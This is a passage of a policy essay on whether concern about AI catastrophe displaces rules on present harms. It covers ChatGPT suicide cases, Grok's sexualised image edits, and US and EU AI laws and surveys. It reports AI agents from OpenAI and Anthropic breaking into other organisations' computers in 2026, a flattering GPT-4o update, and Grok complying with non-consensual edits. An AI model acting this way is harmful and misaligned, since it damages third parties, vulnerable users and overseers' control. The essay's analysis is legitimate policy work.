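None of these claims has gone to a jury, and some of these people might have died regardless of what the chatbot wrote. The chat records can also mislead, because lawyers quote the worst messages from conversations that may contain thousands. But even by OpenAI's account, it was parents who brought the deaths to public attention.

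### More than a million people a week

Lawsuits show a few cases in great detail. In October 2025 OpenAI gave an idea of the scale. It estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

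This number does not measure harm done by ChatGPT. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are thinking about suicide, and some may have found the chatbot comforting or taken its advice to call a crisis line. The count may also include the same people week after week.

The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI cautioned that small errors matter a great deal when something is this rare. If its method wrongly counted one in every 2,000 of the other users, for example, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. Missed cases would instead lower the estimate.

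OpenAI detected this problem itself, and nobody else could have, because only OpenAI can read the conversations. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's replies. In its own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met its standard rose from 77% to 91%. Those conversations were chosen to be hard, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied directly to the 1.2 million people. But if 1% of them got a bad reply, that would still be 12,000 people each week.

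No outsider has checked the estimate or the test. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the number, because companies have little commercial reason to release such findings from their own records. But a bad reply does OpenAI almost no harm unless a family finds the conversation and sues.

Suppose, for illustration, that bad replies contributed to the deaths of one in 1,000 of these people over a year. The total would be more than 1,000 deaths, and in three years it would reach the "thousands" that OpenAI counts as severe harm. But the deaths would happen one at a time, in different countries, and each would look like a private tragedy. The Preparedness Framework is good at identifying sudden disasters but poor at identifying harm like this, which resembles the slow accumulation that Kasirzadeh describes.

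### Sexual images made with Grok

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly, including some pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It scaled these totals up from a sample of 20,000 images, which cannot show how many of the people were real or had agreed to the picture.

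Victims and journalists raised the alarm quickly because anyone could see the images. On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this had turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later the company said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Later that month Reuters journalists asked Grok for such edits and told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. Grok still complied in most attempts, while rival chatbots refused the same requests.

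The rivals' refusals show that existing techniques could have prevented the harm. xAI lacked a strong enough reason to use them before the scandal. Many of the people who made the pictures were paying for Grok, but the harm fell on the women in them, who were not, so it was an externality.

Governments then tried to give xAI a reason to act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that can lead to a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and the European Commission opened one that can lead to a fine of up to 6%. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop making and distributing the images. But an investigation can take years, and a fine would go to a government, not to the women. A woman can ask for a picture to be removed, but she cannot know who has already saved it.

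### Regulators and the law

Most of the pressure on companies has come from American states. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, has also sought information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can reveal what companies know, but any penalty would need a separate case.

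California went further with SB 243, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that runs a companion chatbot must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must publish it. If the company knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give outsiders the kind of figure that OpenAI published by choice.

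Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000. That is a small deterrent for a large company unless thousands of people sue, and each of them has to notice the injury first. The cases that have attracted the most attention, such as the product-liability claims against OpenAI, rely on older law.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, all but one of them Republicans, sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. The eight states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users. In August it had introduced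 ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls.

The states are seeking civil penalties, damages, court orders to change the product, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) also lists a demand that OpenAI stop developing models able to improve themselves unless it can ensure that they share human values. The complaint therefore covers both harm to young users and a central concern of people who worry about AI catastrophe.

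Their model is the long campaign against social media companies. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that by the time of the OpenAI suits, Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. A settlement that large gives every chatbot company a reason to take care. But by then Meta had been running Facebook and Instagram for many years, and some of the children involved had grown up.

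### What developers expect and what goes wrong

Courts and regulators act after harm has occurred, so much depends on whether developers foresee it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe with the harms that journalists report. It draws on 461,181 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models, from the website Hugging Face. Of these, 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were empty templates or referred to another card. The researchers used a language model to categorize the risks described in the cards and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms.

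| Type of harm | Share of the risks developers list | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Faults and limits of the system itself | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control over decisions | under 1% | 2% |

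The biggest gap is in malicious use, which makes up over 22% of recorded incidents, mostly fraud, scams and the manipulation of particular people. One fraudster used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Developers seldom mention such dangers, and when they do, their warnings can be too vague to help. One model card's only warning was that a video model produces realistic faces.

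These figures cover a very mixed group of developers, because anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, including students and hobbyists. Many copy the warnings of the model they started from. The figures are weak evidence about trust-and-safety staff at OpenAI or Meta, who know about fraud, but they do suggest that developers of freely available models can't be relied on to anticipate how criminals will use them.

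Developers mention discrimination more often than it occurs among the recorded incidents, but this doesn't show that they worry about it enough. The database includes only incidents that a journalist found out about, so it would miss a bank's program that quietly refuses loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. Developers may be paying too much attention to bias, or the database may be missing most of it, and the shares aren't enough to tell which.

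Incident counts do not measure severity, since a rude chatbot and a fatal crash each count as one case. Incidents in which an AI system pursued goals of its own made up less than 1% of the database, but it was a snapshot from January 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. It also could not include catastrophes that have not happened yet.

### Late correction

The best reply to all this is that the cases show correction working, only late.

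| Case | Who raised the alarm | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Testers before release, then users and staff | OpenAI restored the old version | Four to five days |
| Grok's sexual images | Victims and journalists | xAI announced limits, which reporters could still get round | About three weeks |
| GPT-4o and suicide | Parents who sued | OpenAI added parental controls and later withdrew the model | Ten months from Adam Raine's death to the withdrawal |
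| Character.AI and teenagers | A mother who sued | The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s | 21 months from Sewell Setzer's death |

All these products are less than five years old, and the companies behind them have already changed their designs, settled claims and faced new laws. Proponents of the neglectedness argument need only show that enough people now work on the harm for one more to make little difference, even if nobody prevented it. Unlike a faulty product, an extinction could not be corrected afterwards.

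This is a good reply for harms like those in the table. In each case the harm was visible, the victim or a relative knew which product was involved, and somebody had evidence. Chat records are especially useful because they preserve what the program wrote. Both political parties also sympathize with parents of teenagers, so an attorney general who sues on their behalf takes little political risk. I expect chatbots to become safer for children whether or not another researcher takes up the subject.

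The reply has a weakness even here. Parents, reporters and state lawyers did much of the correcting, and the companies did less on their own. Proponents can't rely on such people to deal with product harms and also tell the next lawyer or researcher that she isn't needed there. They would be more consistent if they said that the work after a scandal is well staffed but the work before a release is not. If the families are right about what caused the deaths, a few more people designing tests or checking companies' own figures from outside might have prevented some of them.

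Discrimination does not fit the pattern, because its victims seldom learn that a program treated them unfairly. In the best-known American case, Derek Mobley sued the company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed older applicants across the country to join his age discrimination claim. Few people apply to so many companies, notice that they share a software supplier and go to court. The software that misjudged black defendants was in use for years before ProPublica's journalists compared its scores with what the defendants later did.

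Fraud victims usually learn that they have lost money, but they may never find out which program made the fake voice or video, so its maker hears no complaint and pays nothing. People who depend too much on a chatbot may not think it has harmed them, and may protest if the company takes it away, as users of GPT-4o did.

Persuasion, the risk OpenAI moved to its product rules, has the same problem. Someone who has changed her mind after reading messages from a network of fake accounts will not complain, because she doesn't know anything happened to her. Unless investigators at OpenAI or a rival company find the network, nobody will ask OpenAI to correct anything.

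## Whether catastrophic-risk policy has displaced rules on present harms

Companies have often corrected product harms only after a lawsuit, a scandal or an investigation, so victims depend heavily on legislators and regulators. Critics fear that talk of catastrophe takes up those officials' time and shapes the rules they write. Rules on catastrophic risk also matter for the neglectedness argument, because a danger is less neglected once several governments regulate it. When the extinction statement was published in May 2023, hardly any government had rules aimed at catastrophic risk from AI. By December 2026 several did, though some of the rules were not yet in force.

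| Measure | Is it binding? | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Companies choose the contents, though California requires the largest developers to have one | Mostly by the companies themselves |
| SB 53, California | Yes, since January 2026 | No reported penalty |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Registration has opened |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, from the start of 2027 | None yet |
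| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Requests for information, no reported finding of a breach |
| White House accord | No | None |

### Promises and pauses

The frameworks are the oldest of these measures, and a company can rewrite its own. Anthropic had pledged in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Proponents of the neglectedness argument would expect this of a company with close rivals.

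Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its work that summer, as did OpenAI, after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its latest models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

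These pauses slowed the companies down in a race, so they are better evidence of concern than a published framework. But they followed accidents that the victims and the press could see, which companies already have a commercial reason to prevent. Nobody outside the companies ordered the pauses or had the power to decide when training could safely resume.

### What the laws require

SB 53 requires the largest developers in California to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose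 evidence about the risks and gives officials ways to check their claims. Anthropic could still drop its pledge eight weeks after the law took effect, because SB 53 leaves the contents of a framework largely to the company.

SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits their recommendations for the new disclosure rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wiener, who wrote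 both bills, called the omission a mistake.

New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This threshold is far below the five billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe.

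Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Few other rules cover unreleased models. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, and for the market leaders the share is far smaller. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers may never see them.

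The state is at least hiring people to enforce the act. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require independent audits of companies' compliance, which California and New York do not.

The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models. Its strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, one-tenth of New York's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

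So far the Commission has used these powers to ask questions. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case a duty to report does little good.

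The EU may also have trouble punishing anyone for the break-ins, because they happened during tests. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that specialists doubted whether it applied. A Commission official held that the act does apply to a model that breaks out and affects the European market. New York's law might miss a similar case, because its clauses on loss of control and stolen models apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and a loss of control could begin with an accident that hurts nobody.

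The federal government relies on a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Ryan Calo predicted in 2023 that action against extinction would consist of voluntary gestures that require little. The accord fits his prediction so far, but the state laws and the EU's powers do not.

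Legislators no longer neglect catastrophic risk as they did in 2023, but people who can check what companies report are still scarce. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November letter in which three campaign groups told European leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require any company to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). Another disclosure bill would probably add less than the first one did, but an engineer who can test a model for a regulator may be as valuable as proponents of the neglectedness argument believe.

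### How to recognise displacement

Officials may cut back a rule on present harms because they have turned to catastrophic risk, because they think the rule is bad for business, or because they dislike its politics. Comparing the rule before and after the change helps distinguish these motives, as do the reasons people gave and what happened to rules on catastrophic risk at the same time. If officials cut back both kinds of rules together, concern about catastrophe is an unlikely cause. If work on catastrophe survived or grew while work on discrimination shrank, the critics have a better case, though officials may still have had another motive.

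### The American order and the British summit

Before 2023, the main federal document on AI and discrimination in the United States was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, strengthened federal policy on both present harms and catastrophic risk. It told federal agencies to act against discrimination by AI in areas such as housing and public benefits, and it required the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

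Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration called it a barrier to innovation. The revocation ended both the reporting duty for powerful models and the instructions on discrimination, so fear of catastrophe is very unlikely to have been the reason.

The British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where existential risk dominated the roundtables on risk, fits the critique better. The summit did not weaken any rule on discrimination, but it had limited places. The organisers applied the neglectedness argument to the agenda when they left other harms to other bodies, and that reasoning holds only if those bodies address the harms adequately.

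### Two institutes that dropped fairness

Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute that month to test advanced models. Its founding plan covered weapons and loss of control as well as biased outputs, discrimination and harm to privacy. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

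The government divided the subject between security and fairness. The institute kept catastrophic risks and dropped bias, which looks like displacement, but it also kept the present harms that counted as crime, such as fraud and child abuse, and gained a team to study criminal uses of AI. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, presented the change as a step towards growing the economy. The announcement came three days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that AI must stay free of ideological bias and that heavy regulation could kill the industry. Pleasing Washington is a plausible motive, though no minister gave it as one.

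A month later, in March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions for the American institute's research partners had removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". If officials had dropped fairness to focus on catastrophic risk, they would presumably have kept the word "safety". The change came from political opposition to work on bias and from a wish to compete, and it removed terms used by both camps.

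In June the government renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and steered it towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both countries kept only the AI safety work that officials could describe as national security. Timnit Gebru has a further reason to object to that framing, because discrimination falls outside the two institutes' security remit. But nothing suggests that either government would have kept its work on bias if nobody had warned about extinction.

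### Both kinds of law in California and New York

California is the best example of a legislature that handles both subjects. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in the same month that he signed the laws on deepfakes. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom, who was under pressure from the technology industry, thus justified vetoing a law on catastrophic risk with an argument close to the critics' own.

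He signed SB 53 a year later and a law on companion chatbots within weeks of it. In September 2026 he signed laws of both kinds on consecutive days. He signed the laws on AI auditors on 9 September and three laws to protect children online on 10 September, one of which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). On 30 September he signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Business groups had opposed it because they thought its definitions were too broad, an objection unrelated to catastrophic risk.

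New York followed the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 and a law on chatbots and children in October. From June 2027, the chatbot law will restrict manipulative or flattering replies to minors, much like those the withdrawn GPT-4o update produced.

California's legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August 2026, so they do not seem to have run out of time. Most of the bills address children and sexual images, and few address discrimination. Critics who ask what displaces rules on biased lending should therefore consider attention to child safety as well as to extinction risk.

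Worry about catastrophe may still affect future legislation. According to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), California published recommendations on 18 November for further AI safety laws, including security standards and emergency powers. If legislators spend 2027 on these and a bill on discrimination loses its hearing slot, the critics will have a case for displacement that they lacked in 2026.

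### The European code of practice

The best evidence for displacement comes from the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic risk", which it defines to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and security. The Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies may comply in other ways, but regulators will look more favourably on those that follow the code.

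The experts had to decide which risks every company must assess. An early draft required companies to assess the risk of discrimination, but the third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to an optional list. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) criticized this change. Risks to privacy, child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes were also on the optional list. Companies still had to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

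The change meant that a company had to say in advance what level of each compulsory risk would be unacceptable, but did not have to do so for discrimination. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups added that companies could refuse to give businesses using their models information about optional risks the companies had not selected.

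The drafters said that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". This repeats the premise that others already deal with present harms. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, examines those other laws one by one. The relevant parts of the AI Act mostly bind the makers of finished systems. If a small firm builds a hiring program on a large company's biased model, redesigning the program may not remove the bias, and the firm cannot redesign the model. The EU's law on online platforms requires its risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its competition law for large technology companies contains no duty to assess risks to rights.

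The drafters also read the AI Act narrowly. They thought a systemic risk had to arise from the special abilities of the most advanced models, whereas much smaller programs can discriminate. CDT answered that some bias gets worse as models grow, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers.

Concerns about competitiveness played a part too. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors report that one workshop participant wanted the code to require less of companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project, argued that a code that went too far would put its signatories at a disadvantage.

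The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) restored part of what the third draft had removed. A company must always assess the same four risks. It must also list other possible systemic risks, and is meant to consider non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and sexual images made without consent when it does so. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, so a company can consider discrimination and then drop it. WITNESS, a human-rights group that had criticised earlier drafts, wrote in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the final version struck a better balance. Few outsiders will be able to judge whether it does, because companies need to publish only summaries of their assessments, and only in limited circumstances (CSET,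 2025).

Pressure to compete explains why the drafters wanted a short compulsory list, but their view of which dangers were distinctive to powerful models explains why loss of control stayed on it and discrimination came off. People who worry about catastrophe have done much to spread that view, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent of them, chaired a working group. Without that worry, however, there might have been no code on systemic risk in which to include discrimination. The critics can reasonably say that concern about catastrophe helped decide which risks came first, but they would need more evidence to say that discrimination would otherwise have had a stronger rule.

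### The European delay

The AI Act addresses discrimination mainly through its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include programs used in hiring, lending, policing and the courts. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

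The Commission gained its power to fine the makers of powerful models on 2 August 2026 as planned, while the Omnibus delayed the rules on hiring software. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national governments' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities, though a critic could easily see displacement in it. Europe's standards bodies write those standards, and they did not write the code of practice. The Commission had also presented the Omnibus as a way to simplify rules for European businesses, and companies that sell hiring software benefit from the delay regardless of anyone's concern about superintelligence.

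The Omnibus also strengthened protection against one present harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the duties on powerful models. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. The ban came in the same year as the Grok scandal, which involved millions of images and angered politicians.

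There was no such scandal over discrimination. The code's drafters said in 2025 that they were leaving discrimination to other laws, including the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, and the delay undermines that reason. Those chapters will not bind the makers of hiring software until December 2027. Even then, a program already on the market will generally be exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. The Commission is still preparing the form that some users of high-risk systems, including public authorities, must use to assess the effects on people's rights, and it will accept comments until 15 January 2027. In the meantime, an applicant rejected by such a program can still sue under older discrimination law, if they find out why they were rejected.

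## How likely a catastrophe is and whose harm should count

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible will see any effort to prevent one as wasted, even if it takes nothing away from work on discrimination. Erich Grunewald, who found little sign of distraction in his 2023 data, suggested that the two camps really disagree about how large the risks are.

### If both camps agreed on the probability

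We can test his suggestion by asking what the two camps would still argue about if they accepted the same probability. The table uses three invented probabilities of a catastrophe that kills five billion people within ten years.

| Agreed chance | Expected deaths | What people would still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | Very little, except among longtermists |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 million | Whether a small chance of a vast loss outranks a smaller harm that is certain, and whether anyone can reduce the chance |
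| 1 in 10 | 500 million | Who should decide what to do, and what companies owe in the meantime to people their products hurt |

If everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was one in 10 million, most people who now work on AI takeover would probably look for another cause. Longtermists might stay, because a one in 10 million chance of losing 100 trillion future lives is an expected loss of 10 million lives. If the agreed chance were one in ten, hardly anyone could call the subject a distraction. Critics could still object that a few companies were making decisions for everyone, and people whom biased software had kept out of work would still want compensation.

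Grunewald's suggestion therefore works best if the probability of catastrophe is very high or very low. In between, people who agreed on the probability could still disagree about how to weigh small chances against certain harms.

### What 272 specialists thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to put numbers on both kinds of risk. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each specialist rated only the risks they knew about, so the number qualified to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

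For each risk, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable that is harder to count, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

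The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | The same, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
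| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Proponents of the neglectedness argument can point out that the two highest probabilities belong to catastrophic risks. But the severity scores are almost the same. False information, which most people would call a product harm, scores within 0.05 points of the top, and concentration of power was one of the harms that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors accused the pause letter of ignoring. With precautions, the specialists thought some of the critics' concerns were more likely to become catastrophic than AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They gave environmental harm a 12% chance and inequality and unemployment 11%, compared with 9% for such systems.

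The definition of "catastrophic" explains much of this, because a harm can reach $100 billion slowly. One specialist thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years, even with pragmatic precautions. MIT FutureTech, which published the data, notes that when a risk could do several types of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached. A risk that was catastrophic only in financial terms therefore counted the same as one that killed a million people. The 12.8% for false information and the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may describe very different events, and neither can substitute for Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe.

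The probabilities are probably also too high. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although their threshold was 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. They fairly describe the results as a summary of what experts believe.

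It is also unclear how much of each risk the specialists attributed to AI. Slattery (2026) announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, and a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they would barely change, the specialists may have been rating the general state of the world rather than AI's effect on it. One of the specialists illustrated a similar problem with a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates the function of some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The alternative is an expensive blood test that many of them could not get, so the number of deaths caused by the formula depends on what would have happened without it.

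The study measures how bad the risks are, but not how much anyone could do about each one or how many people were already working on it, so it can't show where an extra researcher would do the most good. The last column shows that precautions cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten points. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating that fall as evidence of tractability, because a risk that starts higher has more room to fall.

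### Forecasts without a track record

The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the RAND Corporation, as saying that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

His own team avoided probabilities and asked whether an AI system that wanted to kill everyone could do it. According to his Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat. They concluded a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Engineered pandemics and extreme warming could in principle kill everyone, but either would be immensely difficult to bring about. The AI system would need to aim for extinction, control the physical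 systems involved, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed.

This is a good reason to lower an estimate of extinction, but it has little bearing on smaller catastrophes. Vermeer's team considered only the death of every human being. By his own figures, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so it would not count as extinction. It would still be far worse than the five billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition. Vermeer is also more cautious than some who cite him. The Los Angeles Times columnist declared that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind, but Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build a system with all four abilities, perhaps by accident.

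El Louadi's essay *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) makes a broader objection. The usual extinction story requires a machine that keeps improving itself, becomes aware of its strategic position and resists all attempts to align it. El Louadi argues that nobody had observed any of these things, although the mathematician I. J. Good described the self-improving machine in 1965. He concludes that sixty years without such evidence should make people more sceptical, and that officials should deal first with job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power.

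How much more sceptical we should be depends on how likely the signs were to have appeared by now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a real danger would have had a 50% chance of showing signs by 2025. If no signs have appeared, they should lower their estimate to about 5%. If they think the signs had only a 10% chance of appearing so early, they should lower it only to about 9%. For most of those sixty years no computer could hold a conversation, so the long wait is weaker evidence than it sounds.

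El Louadi also argues that progress is slowing. Spending on AI research rose from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as the best models approach that limit. His observation that AI companies were still directing their own research at the time is more relevant, though it could go out of date quickly.

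### The break-ins of 2026 as evidence

Part of the essay went out of date within months. El Louadi wrote that AI systems had shown no autonomous agency, which is hard to maintain after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

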